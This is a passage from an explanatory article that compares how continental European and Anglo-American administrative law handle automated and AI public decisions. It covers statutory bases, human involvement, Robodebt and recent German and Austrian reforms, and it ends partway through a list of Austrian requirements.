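# AI accountability in continental European and Anglo-American administrative law

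## What is administrative law, and how do the two traditions differ?

Administrative law governs dealings between public authorities and the people subject to them. It determines who may use a public power, what procedure officials must follow and which court can overturn their decisions. Public bodies now use software to grant benefits, place teachers in schools, select people for fraud checks and guide police work, and lawyers ask the same questions about these systems that they have long asked about officials. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, the rules come mostly from general codes of procedure and the rulings of specialised judges. In the United Kingdom and the United States, people take disputes with public authorities to the ordinary courts, and in England judges made most of the rules.

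### A bonus refused on a screen

In a hypothetical case, a restaurant owner, Mrs Ratatouille, applies online for a €5,000 bonus that her government offers to restaurants with heavy losses from the Covid pandemic. She fills in every field, but the platform blocks the application and displays a message that she is not eligible. It gives no reason and does not let her resubmit. When she asks the office in charge, it tells her that the block amounts to a formal denial. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, traces the main events to a real case that a Dutch expert described to colleagues in 2024.

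She might demand reasons, human review, a court ruling or compensation. In *Case 1*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and experts on nine other legal systems worked out what she would get in each system. They all agree that a court can still review the refusal when software was used. In the EU, she can also invoke Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that software makes alone. How she gets to court, however, depends on a few concepts that lawyers in the two traditions handle differently.

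A German lawyer would first ask whether the message on the screen is an administrative act (*Verwaltungsakt*), meaning a decision by which a public body settles a person's legal position in a particular case. The applicant can lodge a formal objection only against such an act. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, who wrote the German answer, note that the message might merely inform her that she does not qualify and leave the binding decision to an official. The office's reply removes this doubt, because it indicates that no further decision will follow. The District Court of Amsterdam faced the same question in May 2022. A man had applied for Covid support through a digital form, which stopped him with a notice that his housing costs were too low. The authority argued that his screenshot of the notice was not a decision. The court held that it was, because the notice refused him the money and gave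 the reason. Similarly, under US federal law, the courts generally review only "final agency action".

Discretion is the freedom a statute leaves an official to choose among lawful outcomes. If the law grants the bonus to every restaurant whose turnover fell by a fixed percentage, the official has no discretion. If it asks the office to favour the restaurants most in need, the official has to weigh one case against another. Discretion limits how far a judge can go in judicial review, which is a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully. German administrative courts, which are separate from the ordinary courts and hear disputes with public bodies, review lawfulness in full but leave questions of expediency to the authority. If the statute entitles every restaurant that meets its conditions to the bonus, and Mrs Ratatouille meets them all, the court will grant it to her. If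 the statute leaves the office a choice, the court will order it to decide again.

Anthony, the expert on the United Kingdom, starts instead with the 1948 *Wednesbury* case, under which a decision is unlawful if no reasonable decision-maker could have taken it. In Anthony's view, an arbitrary refusal of this kind would appear to meet that test. American lawyers would argue from due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before government takes life, liberty or property. Their argument is weaker because the leading Supreme Court ruling, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), concerned people who lost a benefit they were already receiving, whereas Mrs Ratatouille never received hers.

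### How France came to have separate law and courts for the state

The kings of France did not want judges to review their administration. Bell and Lichère (2022), in *The Distinction between Public Law and Private Law*, cite an edict of February 1641 that barred the *parlements*, courts whose aristocratic judges were in conflict with the crown, from hearing cases about the state. The revolutionaries also distrusted the ordinary judges, and their law of August 1790 forbade judges to interfere with administrative bodies in any way, on pain of losing office. The administration therefore had to hear complaints against itself. Bonaparte's regime created the Conseil d'État (Council of State) in 1799 as heir to the king's council. This step completed French administrative justice, according to *Administrative Justice in Europe*, a report from ACA-Europe, the association of Europe's supreme administrative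 courts. The Conseil d'État still advises the government and serves as the highest administrative court.

The best-known statement of why the state needs its own law comes from the Tribunal des conflits' *Arrêt Blanco*, a case about an accident in Bordeaux. On 3 November 1871, Agnès Blanco, aged five and a half, was passing the tobacco warehouse when employees pushed a wagon out from inside. It knocked her over and crushed her thigh, and she lost the leg. Her father sued the state and four workers in the civil court, which accepted the case. The prefect, the central government's local representative, then claimed it for the administrative jurisdiction. According to the ruling, he argued that the state's responsibility for its agents depends on rules that vary from one public service to another.

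The Tribunal des conflits, the court that decides which of the two court systems should hear a case, agreed with him on 8 February 1873. It reasoned that the civil code deals with relations between private persons and so cannot govern the state's liability for harm done by people it employs in a public service. That liability has its own rules, which vary with the needs of the service and the need to reconcile the state's rights with private ones. Because these special rules applied, the judges concluded that only the administrative courts could hear the claim.

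*150 ans de l'arrêt Blanco*, a speech Tabuteau (2023) gave as head of the Conseil d'État, calls the ruling a myth, meaning that it lives on apart from the law it laid down. The core of Blanco still holds, since administrative courts hear liability claims against administrative public services unless a statute provides otherwise. But the Blanco family's own case would probably go to a civil court today, because Parliament moved claims for damage by vehicles there in 1957 and judges have read "vehicle" broadly enough to cover a handcart. The ruling's restrictive tone is also outdated. The state's liability has steadily widened, and in some situations the state now pays without being at fault.

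Although France is a civil-law country, Napoleon's codes covered private and criminal law but left out the general principles of administrative law. The members of the Conseil d'État developed those principles case by case, much as English judges built the common law. They have done so mainly through the annulment action (*recours pour excès de pouvoir*), a suit asking the court to strike down an unlawful act. Lanna, the French expert, expects Mrs Ratatouille to succeed in having the refusal declared void, because it did not disclose that an algorithm was used to reach it.

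### Germany, Italy and Spain

In 1987 the Conseil constitutionnel, which checks French legislation against the constitution, gave constitutional protection to the rule that, with some exceptions, only the administrative courts may annul decisions the executive makes in exercising public power. Bell and Lichère consider this unusual in Europe, and neighbouring systems differ in ways that matter to someone who wants to sue.

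Germany has a full hierarchy of administrative courts, but Article 34 of its constitution, the Basic Law, keeps compensation claims against the state in the ordinary courts. In France, the Tribunal des conflits sent such a claim to the administrative courts in the Blanco case. In the classic French suit, the claimant challenges the refusal, whereas in Germany Mrs Ratatouille would sue for the bonus itself. The German court would examine whether she has a right to it, so a refusal with formal defects would stand if she turned out not to qualify.

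Italy also has a Council of State that both advises and judges, with regional administrative tribunals below it. The Italian constitution divides cases between the ordinary and administrative courts according to what the claimant wants to protect. Ordinary courts protect rights, while administrative courts protect "legitimate interests" (roughly, a person's interest in a public body using its power lawfully) and, in certain fields listed in statutes, rights as well. Spain has specialised judges for administrative disputes, but they belong to the ordinary judiciary. In this respect, Spain is closer to England than to France (Bell and Lichère).

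### Dicey's objection

The Victorian constitutional lawyer Albert Venn Dicey made the classic English case against the French system. His *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885) treated the rule of law as the distinguishing feature of the English constitution. He meant that nobody may suffer in body or goods except for a breach of law established in the ordinary courts, and that officials and citizens answer to the same law before the same judges. A constable who arrests someone without authority is liable like any private person who locks up a neighbour. Dicey thought that discretion always leaves room for arbitrariness, and he saw far more of it on the Continent. He objected to French administrative law (*droit administratif*) because it applied special principles to the state and took disputes involving the state away from the ordinary courts.

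Dicey later thought better of the French system than his book suggested. Bell and Lichère (2022), in *Introduction*, rely on John Allison's research on Dicey's later and often unpublished writing, in which he admired what the French had achieved and described their administrative judges as almost equivalent to judges. He still worried about separate principles and separate courts.

Bell and Lichère's description of French law offers a good reply to that worry. The French state can do things no citizen can, such as expropriating a house to build a railway line, and in return it has duties no citizen has. It must show that it had authority to act, that it pursued a permitted aim and that the burden was not excessive, and it must give its reasons. A private buyer can back out of buying a house on a whim, but a ministry that acted that way would be abusing its power. The same reasoning applies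 to software. Private law seldom obliges a shop to explain why its program denied a customer a discount. On French reasoning, a ministry whose program denies someone a public bonus does owe an explanation, because it is exercising public authority over a person who cannot go elsewhere.

English law has partly moved away from Dicey's position. Judges have built up a distinct law of judicial review, which he would not have recognised as part of the English constitution, but claimants bring their cases to the High Court, as he would have wished. In the 1950s, a committee under Lord Franks examined the control of ministers' powers and invited the head of the Conseil d'État to give evidence, but it recommended nothing from the French model.

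### The main codes

These are the general laws from which lawyers in each country start:

- France has the code on relations between the public and the administration (*Code des relations entre le public et l'administration*), in force since 2016, which brings together the rules on decisions, reasons and access to documents and adds duties of disclosure for decisions that rest on algorithms.
- Germany has the Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), which defines the administrative act and the duty to give reasons, and which, as Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements*, points out, covered partly automated acts from the start.
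- Italy has Law 241/1990 on administrative procedure, which directs public bodies to work with automated tools but, as Galetta and D'Ancona (2026), in *Italy*, note, does not define an automated decision.
- Spain has two laws: Law 39/2015 governs procedure between public bodies and the public, and Law 40/2015 governs the public sector's own legal regime and defines automated action, in the words of della Cananea (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards*, by "the absence of intervention by employees".
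- The United States has the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases and when courts may review them.
- England has no comparable code; legislation and court rules settle how to apply for judicial review, but judges developed the grounds for it, such as illegality, unfair procedure and unreasonableness.

### Rules that people write and rules that software learns

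A rule-based program applies conditions that people have written. Conticelli thinks the bonus platform is one, in which case an official who opened it could find the condition that Mrs Ratatouille failed, or the error that made it look as if she had. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data. A tax office might train one on past audits to score the risk of each new return, without anyone deciding how much each entry should count. Language models are learned models too. Wolswinkel (2022) counts both kinds as artificial intelligence in *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI*, written for the Council of Europe, but warns that a single approach may not suit all systems.

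The experts on the bonus case disagree about whether the difference between the two kinds of software matters legally. Anthony says it does not in the United Kingdom, where a decision is either lawful or unlawful. The American and Dutch experts also expect courts to draw little or no distinction. Parona, who answered for the EU's own institutions, thinks it does matter, because a judge can reconstruct afterwards which requirement a rule-based program found missing and then rule on eligibility. D'Ancona observes that Italian courts seem to have worked out a method of review for rule-based programs only. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the legal standard can stay the same for both kinds of software even though the evidence a judge needs to apply it is much harder to obtain when the program is not rule-based.

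In *Comparative Law of Public Automated Decision-Making*, Hofmann distinguishes the program, which works like a general rule for every case, from the decision in one person's case. He argues that with advanced AI, the source code may show how the system works as a whole without explaining how it reached a specific decision.

### "Algorithmic accountability" in English

English-language writers on technology policy who use this phrase usually mean ways of examining a whole system. In an audit, testers probe the software, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. An impact assessment is a document in which an agency states, ideally before it switches the system on, whom the system could harm and what the agency will do about it. Fairness metrics compare groups statistically, for example by measuring whether innocent people from one ethnic group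 come under suspicion of fraud more often than innocent people from another. Transparency, in this literature, usually means publicly disclosing a system's existence, purpose and data, and sometimes its code.

Such methods can uncover a pattern that no single applicant could see, but they do little for Mrs Ratatouille. An audit might find that the platform treats men and women alike, and she would still have neither reasons for the decision nor a bonus. Administrative law begins with her claim against the authority, which a judge can enforce. But because it depends on people who complain one at a time, it can miss those patterns. Wolswinkel asks whether stronger individual rights at the end of a decision process are enough when the system is complex.

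English-speaking administrative lawyers do work on these problems in their own terms. Wolswinkel reviews several, including Jennifer Cobbe and Rebecca Williams. They ask whether an agency that relies on software has handed over a power that the statute gave to the agency alone, and whether it has "fettered" its discretion, that is, restricted its own judgment where the law expects it to consider each case.

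### The 2026 comparative study

Mrs Ratatouille's case comes from a study that fills the first 2026 issue of the *Italian Journal of Public Law*. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*, by Ferrari Zumbini (2026), who led the project from Naples, describes its design. The study covers eleven legal systems: Austria, China, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. National experts answered six general questions, such as what the legal basis for automation is and who builds the software, and then seven hypothetical cases. Besides the bonus, the cases include a licence for a newspaper kiosk, the assignment of teachers to schools, a reorganised bus service and the detection of tax and welfare fraud.

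The method, known as the Common Core, comes from a private-law project that Mauro Bussani and Ugo Mattei launched in 1993. Researchers give every expert the same facts and ask how the dispute would end, taking account of statutes, court rulings, scholarship and official practice. This guards against assuming that two countries apply a shared legal term in the same way, or that different terms lead to different results. The experts met in Rome in April 2024, replaced one case, added another and revised the rest so that each could in theory arise in all eleven systems. They finished their reports at the end of 2024, and the Italian and American reports were updated in October 2025. Della Cananea compares two of the cases and finds shared principles but also marked differences, above all over access to the code.

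The answers are informed predictions, usually by one or two scholars per country, and few rest on a ruling about similar facts. Some experts found the bonus case a poor fit for their countries. Nyman-Metcalf thought it unlikely in Estonia, where a public service must let people resume an interrupted application. The American experts knew of no exact parallel, since US agencies had used AI mostly to detect fraudulent claims for Covid aid rather than to decide who was eligible. Every hypothetical begins with someone ready to complain, so the study cannot show how many people in Mrs Ratatouille's position would read the message on the screen and give up.

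## Does a public body need a statute before software may decide?

Before complaining about missing reasons, Mrs Ratatouille can ask whether the law allowed a platform to refuse her the bonus at all. Every legal system in the comparison requires the authority to have a legal basis for the refusal, but they differ on whether it needs a further one to let software make that decision. German federal law requires one, the French parliament has granted one to public bodies in general, and the Italian courts did not require one.

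### The principle of legality

German lawyers divide the principle of legality, the idea that public bodies are subject to the law, into two rules. An authority may never act against a statute (*Vorrang des Gesetzes*, precedence of statute). For some actions, especially those that restrict people's rights, it also needs a statute that permits the action (*Vorbehalt des Gesetzes*, reservation of statute). In those cases, it is not enough that no statute forbids the action.

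The Federal Constitutional Court widened the reservation in the 1970s. In 1972, in a case about a prisoner's letter that officials had stopped under internal prison rules, it held that the state needs a statute to restrict a prisoner's basic rights. Lawyers had long assumed that the state could run prisons and schools without statutes, because prisoners and pupils stood in a special relationship to it. Later rulings developed the essential-matters doctrine (*Wesentlichkeitstheorie*), under which parliament itself must settle questions essential to basic rights rather than leave them to the executive.

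In 1978 the court applied the doctrine to a new technology, the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. It held that only parliament could decide whether to allow the civilian use of nuclear energy. The statute could leave out the engineering details and refer to "the state of science and technology", so that the safety standard would rise as knowledge improved. The judges added that parliament may have to reconsider its decision if unforeseen developments undermine it. This reasoning applies fairly well to software. Parliament would decide whether software may decide benefit claims, and ordinances and technical standards would cover the rest.

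English judges also require legal authority for an invasion of recognised rights. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), they held the king's messengers liable for breaking into a writer's house and seizing his papers, because no law authorised it. Outside such rights, the state has more freedom. James Malone, whose telephone the police had tapped, lost his case in the High Court in 1979. No statute permitted the tapping, but the judge held that the police did not need one because they had committed no legal wrong against Malone. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the United Kingdom in his case in 1984, and Parliament passed an act on interception the following year.

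EU data protection law sets a minimum for all member states. Article 22 of the GDPR allows software alone to take decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person in only three situations: the person consents, a contract makes it necessary, or EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. A public authority can seldom rely on consent or a contract, so in practice it needs an authorising law. Article 22 protects only individuals, so it would not normally help a company that owned the restaurant.

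### Section 35a, condition by condition

The German parliament added section 35a to the Administrative Procedure Act in 2017. The section allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation.

The section applies only when software issues the act without human involvement. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026) mentions the traffic light as a textbook example, since a red light is legally an order to everyone who approaches it. The section does not cover a program that merely drafts a decision or recommends one to an official, and German law places few restrictions on such programs. How much the official must then contribute is a separate question.

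Next, the authority must find a legal provision that allows full automation for this kind of decision, because it cannot choose suitable procedures by itself. According to the committee report from when parliament introduced the section, the section's purposes include leaving that choice to the legislature and warning lawmakers to automate only what is suitable. The provision need not come entirely from parliament. Automated vehicle registration rests on a clause in the Road Traffic Act together with an ordinance, and automated notices of the broadcasting fee on a treaty between the federal states. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name these two as the practical examples so far, although a few other statutes, such as the one on federal travel expenses, contain similar permissions.

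Finally, the authority must have neither discretion over the outcome nor a margin of appreciation (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) in judging whether the legal conditions are met. An examiner who decides whether an answer is "satisfactory" has such a margin, and a court will not normally replace the examiner's mark with its own. If Mrs Ratatouille's bonus depends only on a fixed fall in turnover, the authority has neither, and a legal provision could let the platform decide.

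Scholars disagree about whether software may apply statutory phrases such as "prevailing public interest". Courts fully review how an authority applies them, so the authority has no legal margin of judgment, but no simple program could apply them. Some scholars therefore read section 35a as covering only simple decisions. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer regret that the section's legislative history gives this reading no support. The opposite problem arises when a statute grants discretion but the facts leave only one lawful outcome. Some scholars would allow automation there, and they treat discretion that an authority has bound by internal guidelines as a borderline case.

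Section 24 imposes a related duty. An authority that uses software to issue acts must consider any facts an applicant reports that matter to the individual case, even if the automatic procedure would not pick them up, for example because the form has no field for them.

Most scholars think that if no provision had allowed the bonus platform to refuse applications, the refusal would be unlawful but not void. A void act has no effect from the start, whereas an unlawful one binds the applicant unless she contests it in time, usually within a month. The authority could not repair the defect afterwards and would have to begin a new procedure. But Mrs Ratatouille might gain nothing by contesting the refusal if she missed the turnover threshold, because many scholars see section 35a as a procedural rule, and under section 46 a court will not annul an act for a procedural error that obviously made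 no difference to the result. The consequences are more serious when software makes a discretionary decision. Because nobody exercised the judgment the statute called for, the act is defective in substance and may be void.

### Tax offices, welfare offices and Bavaria

German tax and welfare offices have their own procedural codes. Section 155(4) of the Tax Code allows tax offices to assess taxes exclusively by automated means unless something about the case gives a reason for an official to handle it. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code uses the same test for welfare decisions. Unlike section 35a, these sections permit full automation without a further provision, and neither mentions discretion.

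The tax rules also set out how a case reaches a human. A risk management system flags unusual returns using confidential criteria, officials select others at random, and taxpayers can ask for a human to handle their case by filling in a special section of the return. Welfare law and the general act have no equivalent to that section of the return.

The federal states have procedural acts for their own authorities. Seven have copied section 35a, but Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 includes none of that section's conditions. The act requires authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to offer advice and hearings by non-digital means, with contact details that are easy to find. By early December 2026, the Bavarian parliament had also passed a law that expressly allows AI to make discretionary decisions. According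 to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the law covers administrative matters of every kind, and the state government considers grants, procurement, admission of traders to markets and simple building permits the most sensible places to start.

### France: a general permission with conditions

Since June 2018, French law has allowed public bodies in general to take individual decisions based solely on an algorithm. Parliament added this permission to the 1978 data protection act, which had previously barred decisions based only on automated profiling. A group of senators challenged the change before the Conseil constitutionnel, arguing that ministers would be handing over their rule-making power to algorithms, including some that define their own rules.

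The Conseil rejected the argument in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. It reasoned that the new provision lets an administration apply only rules and criteria that the administration has defined in advance. A program gains no power to decide without a legal basis or to apply anything other than the law in force. The Conseil then relied on several conditions when it upheld the provision:

- The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main characteristics to the person concerned on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis of a decision.
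- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely on the algorithm alone when it decides the appeal. A court can also review the decision and order the authority to disclose how the algorithm works.
- The processing may not use sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions.

The Conseil also required the authority to master the processing and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the processing was applied to their case. The judges concluded that an individual decision may not be based solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the authority's control and validation.

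This exclusion does not cover all machine learning. A tax office could train a model once, freeze it and approve it without letting it revise its own rules, though the office would still have to explain the result in detail, which may be difficult with a complex model. A system that updated itself every night on new returns would fall under the exclusion unless someone validated each update. French law therefore limits software according to whether the authority still understands and controls it, and has no counterpart to the German bar on fully automating discretionary decisions.

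### Italy and Spain

Italian judges dealt with the question in cases about teachers whom the education ministry's software had sent to distant provinces. The regional administrative tribunal in Rome objected to the automation itself, because an impersonal procedure could not replace the work of an official. The Council of State disagreed, and in judgment 8472 of December 2019 it described the algorithm as an organisational module and a tool of procedure and inquiry. The ministry still needed a statute for its power to assign teachers, but it could choose how to organise the work. The judges saw no reason to confine software to decisions without discretion, but they attached conditions. One was knowability, which requires that people be able to find out that an algorithm is used and understand its logic and criteria.

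Parliament has since passed Law 132 of September 2025, which directs Italian public bodies to use AI to work faster and better. Ferrari Zumbini counts it as one of two exceptions among her eleven systems, which generally lack broad legal bases. The law also narrows what the courts had allowed, by requiring that AI only support the person who decides and making that person alone responsible for the decision.

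Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 defines automated action but lets the administration choose which decisions to automate. Before automating anything, an authority must name the body that writes the specifications, maintains and supervises the system and, where appropriate, audits the source code. It must also name the body responsible if someone challenges the result. Under a royal decree of 2021, the head of the competent national body authorises each automated action by resolution and publishes the resolution online. A German authority would need a legal provision to automate a decision.

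Some Spanish regions have passed their own laws. A 2019 Galician law encouraged public bodies to use algorithms, while Aragon's Law 5/2021 forbids automated acts where the decision involves subjective criteria. Aragon's rule resembles the German bar on automating discretionary decisions, but it depends on the type of criterion. It would forbid automating a decision based on a test like "artistic merit", even where the official who applied the test had no choice about the outcome.

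Austria shows that a special statute can be necessary for practical reasons. Its general procedure act requires the responsible person to approve written decisions and to be named in them. The Constitutional Court therefore allowed automated decisions only where a specific law assigns them to the competent authority and dispenses with the signature. *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 the National Council, the lower house of parliament, passed a general legal basis for fully automated decisions and for benefits that people receive without applying.

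### The United Kingdom and the United States

The United Kingdom has no general act on automated decisions. Ferrari Zumbini calls its approach "negative authorisation", meaning that a public body may use AI unless doing so breaches human rights law, data protection law or the judge-made grounds of judicial review. This matches the reasoning in Malone's case, where conduct was lawful because no law prohibited it.

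Parliament has, however, legislated for software where it was worried about who counts as the decision-maker. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to take the minister's decisions, provided an officer is responsible for its operation. In 2020, after taxpayers had argued that computer-issued notices were invalid because the law required an officer to issue them, Parliament allowed the tax authority to use a computer for such tasks and backdated the rule. These provisions come close to what section 35a requires, but they protect the department against a technical objection and do not make lawmakers consider whether the decision is suitable for a machine.

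In the United States, a federal agency has only the powers that Congress has given it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside actions that exceed those powers, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. But courts are reviewing whether the agency has the power to act, and an agency that may deny a benefit does not usually need a second statute to let software deny it.

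Presidents have filled part of the gap with instructions to agencies. A 2023 order from the Biden administration and a 2024 memorandum from its budget office told each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and track its uses of AI. The Trump administration revoked them and adopted a policy that puts competitiveness and deregulation first. The sitting president can withdraw such instructions at any time, and executive orders normally include a clause that denies individuals any right to enforce them in court.

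### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how decisions made by software can be unlawful even when a statute permits its use. From 2015 the government used the scheme to reclaim welfare payments. A program compared each person's annual income in tax office records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency every fortnight. If the figures did not match, the agency asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes for jobs they had held years before. If the person sent neither an answer nor payslips, the program divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from those averages.

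Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed unemployment benefit for the other half, when he earned nothing. The program would average his annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, giving A$1,000 for each, including those in which he had no work. It would then treat him as having hidden income and been overpaid, although he had reported every dollar correctly.

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, and a debt arose only if the agency had paid more than the person was entitled to. Average income cannot establish such a debt for someone whose earnings varied. Staff had previously asked employers for payslips in many such cases, but under Robodebt the person had to disprove the debt. In November 2019, the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato. The Federal Court declared, by consent,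 that the agency's information could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the debt.

By then the agency had claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people on this basis, and the government later settled a class action. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation, but that the proposal put to cabinet in 2015 said that no change in the law was needed.

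In Australia, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 let the head of the department arrange for computer programs to take any decision that the department could take under social security law. Robodebt still broke the more basic rule that an authority must not act against a statute, using a simple rule-based program that divided one number by another.

A general permission like section 6A would therefore not prevent a second Robodebt. Nor would section 35a, if lawmakers wrote only that the agency "may issue debt notices automatically". A legal provision would have protected people only if it had set out the method for calculating debts, because ministers would then have had to ask parliament to replace actual earnings with averages. The German duty to investigate would also have helped. It requires the authority to establish the relevant facts on its own initiative, so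 the agency could not have treated a missing payslip as proof of a debt.

### The German bills of 2025 and 2026

The German government has been revising the Administrative Procedure Act but has not so far loosened section 35a. In October 2025, the interior ministry's draft law to cut red tape, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (Bundesinnenministerium, 2025), proposed new rules on early public participation and left the section unchanged. In a progress report in June 2026, the federal government announced a further reform of the act, which it aimed to bring to cabinet by the end of the year (Bundesregierung, 2026). Press coverage of the ministry's draft in November, such as *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* (2026), focused on permits that businesses would obtain automatically if the authority did not answer within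 three months. Under these rules too, the applicant receives a decision that no official made. The scholar Jan Ziekow has cited existing rules of this kind against the view that every administrative act needs a human will behind it.

The bill on AI in migration administration is more ambitious and covers asylum, visas and residence permits. According to *Automatisiert ins Risiko* (Köver and Biselli 2026), the cabinet approved it in late July 2026, a committee of the Bundestag (the federal parliament) heard experts on 23 November, and the Bundestag was still considering it on 26 November.

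The June version from the Bundesinnenministerium (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung*, leaves every decision to staff, so section 35a does not apply. The government needs a statute for another reason. The bill lets authorities use applicants' personal data to train AI, and since a ruling on the census in 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court has treated the state's use of personal data as an interference with a basic right. The draft contains three powers:

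- Authorities may use data that they have already collected to train, validate and test automated applications, if the applications serve their tasks and the data are necessary.
- They may analyse completed cases for patterns, but they may not use the results to assess or predict the behaviour of individuals.
- They may compare an applicant's statements with public information on the internet if they have well-founded doubts about a statement that matters to the decision, and an official must evaluate the results.

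The power over internet searches is fairly specific, because it sets out when a search is allowed and what must happen afterwards. The training power does not specify a system or type of decision, and Köver and Biselli note that it also covers sensitive data, such as religion and sexual orientation. They quote an example from the government's explanatory notes, in which developers teach a system when to decide an asylum application, which statements meet the conditions and how to check the evidence. An official still signs the decision after receiving the system's suggestion, but parliament will have said very little about a tool that could influence thousands of decisions. This lack of detail is the bill's weak point under the essential-matters doctrine. The same court has already required precise statutory limits for data analysis by the police.

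Critics of the bill have focused on data protection and errors. *Lieber schlecht als recht* (Priebe and Känner, 2026) argues that the bill fails to provide the legally secure framework it promises. *Künstliche Intelligenz in Asylverfahren* (MiGAZIN, 2026) reports that Yana Gospodinova of the Catholic charity Caritas warned at the hearing that a system trained on old decisions could repeat old mistakes. In the first half of 2026, 5,338 people whom the migration office had rejected obtained protection after all, 3,529 of them through the courts. These figures leave out the total number of rejections, so they do not give the error rate, but they show that past decisions are an unreliable guide to correct ones. Joscha Rasch of the Hessian interior ministry defended the training power as essential to faster and more uniform decisions.

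### Is the German rule too rigid?

Nine years after section 35a took effect, German authorities hardly use fully automated procedures outside tax. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer attribute this partly to the restrictive legal framework. They find the tax and welfare wording more adaptable because it lets the range of cases that need an official shrink as software improves. On this view, an authority should not have to wait for lawmakers before automating something trivial.

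The low number of uses is weak evidence against the section, however. The same paper describes officials who are reluctant to go digital, citizens who distrust the state with their data, and sixteen states and a federal government that each choose their own digital strategy. All of these would slow automation however the section was worded. Lawmakers can also lift the restriction by passing a more specific statute, which takes precedence over the general act. They did so for the broadcasting fee, and Bavaria did so for its own authorities. Section 35a sets a default that lawmakers have to depart from openly, and that openness is worth the few lines of statute it requires.

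The bar on discretion is harder to defend in its present form. It blocks automation of a case with only one lawful outcome if the statute happens to grant discretion, yet it allows automation under statutory phrases that no simple program can apply. It also doesn't apply once an official signs the decision. Section 35a requires a special provision before software may issue a routine fee notice, but not when a learned model recommends whom to investigate and an official follows it, even though that is among the most difficult decisions.

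Bavaria will now try doing without the bar. Florian Herrmann, who heads the state chancellery, told the Bavarian parliament that courts also overturn decisions made by humans and that AI would base decisions on broader knowledge. Horst Arnold of the Social Democrats predicted a flood of lawsuits. German courts annul a discretionary decision if the authority did not weigh the individual case, so a trader who loses a market pitch to a competitor can ask the court whether the software weighed the case, and the authority will have to show that it did.

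## What must a human official still do?

Even where a statute lets software issue a decision, other rules may require an official to approve it, check it or decide again if someone objects. Some of these rules rest on the older idea that a decision is an act of will and therefore requires a person.

### Does a decision need a human mind?

In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to waive. After speaking to both men, an officer entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter said that the office had agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and that this sum included interest. The officer never read the letter. Pintarich paid on time, but in 2016 the office agreed to waive only a very small part of the interest. He argued that it had already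 waived the rest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia read the letter as Pintarich had, but two of them dismissed his appeal. They reasoned that a decision generally involves a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had sent the letter without reaching any conclusion, partly because he wrongly believed that he could not waive more than A$75,000. Justice Kerr dissented, pointing out that nothing had warned Pintarich of a mistake and that a person can make a decision without any explicit mental engagement. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

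The majority's test let the tax office rely on its own officer's inattention. Taken literally, it would also mean that software alone can never make a decision, so a person refused by a program might have no decision to challenge. Section 6A of Australian social security law avoids this problem by treating a computer's decision as the department head's own.

German law interprets an administrative act by what its recipient could understand. The act takes effect with the content the authority announces, whatever the official intended. A German tax office in the same position would have had to either show that the letter contained an obvious slip or withdraw the waiver under rules that protect people who relied on it.

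Austria's Constitutional Court held in 1987 that the authority named in an automated decision must really have caused it and must be able to exert a determining influence on the automated process. According to the court, the constitution does not require anyone to be able to trace the decision back to what went on in a particular person's mind.

### The Austrian reform of 2026

Austria's general procedure act still required human approval even for decisions that machines produced in bulk, and a decision without approval did not legally exist. In its explanatory notes, which the Austrian Parliament published with the bill, the government describes the new section 18a as a general exception to this rule. The second chamber approved the reform on 8 October 2026, against the votes of the opposition parties, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The reform takes effect once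 the government publishes it in the federal gazette.

Under Austria's section 18a, the highest authority in a field, usually a ministry, lists by ordinance the matters that software may decide. If it has not listed a matter, the authority that handles that matter may list it. The notes do not rule out automating discretionary decisions from the outset, because an authority can settle in advance how it will use its discretion. Cornelißen (2026) concludes in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* that Austria goes further than Germany, whose section 35a bars fully automating discretionary decisions.

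The authority must keep the determining influence that the court demanded in 1987. The act lists the minimum for this:

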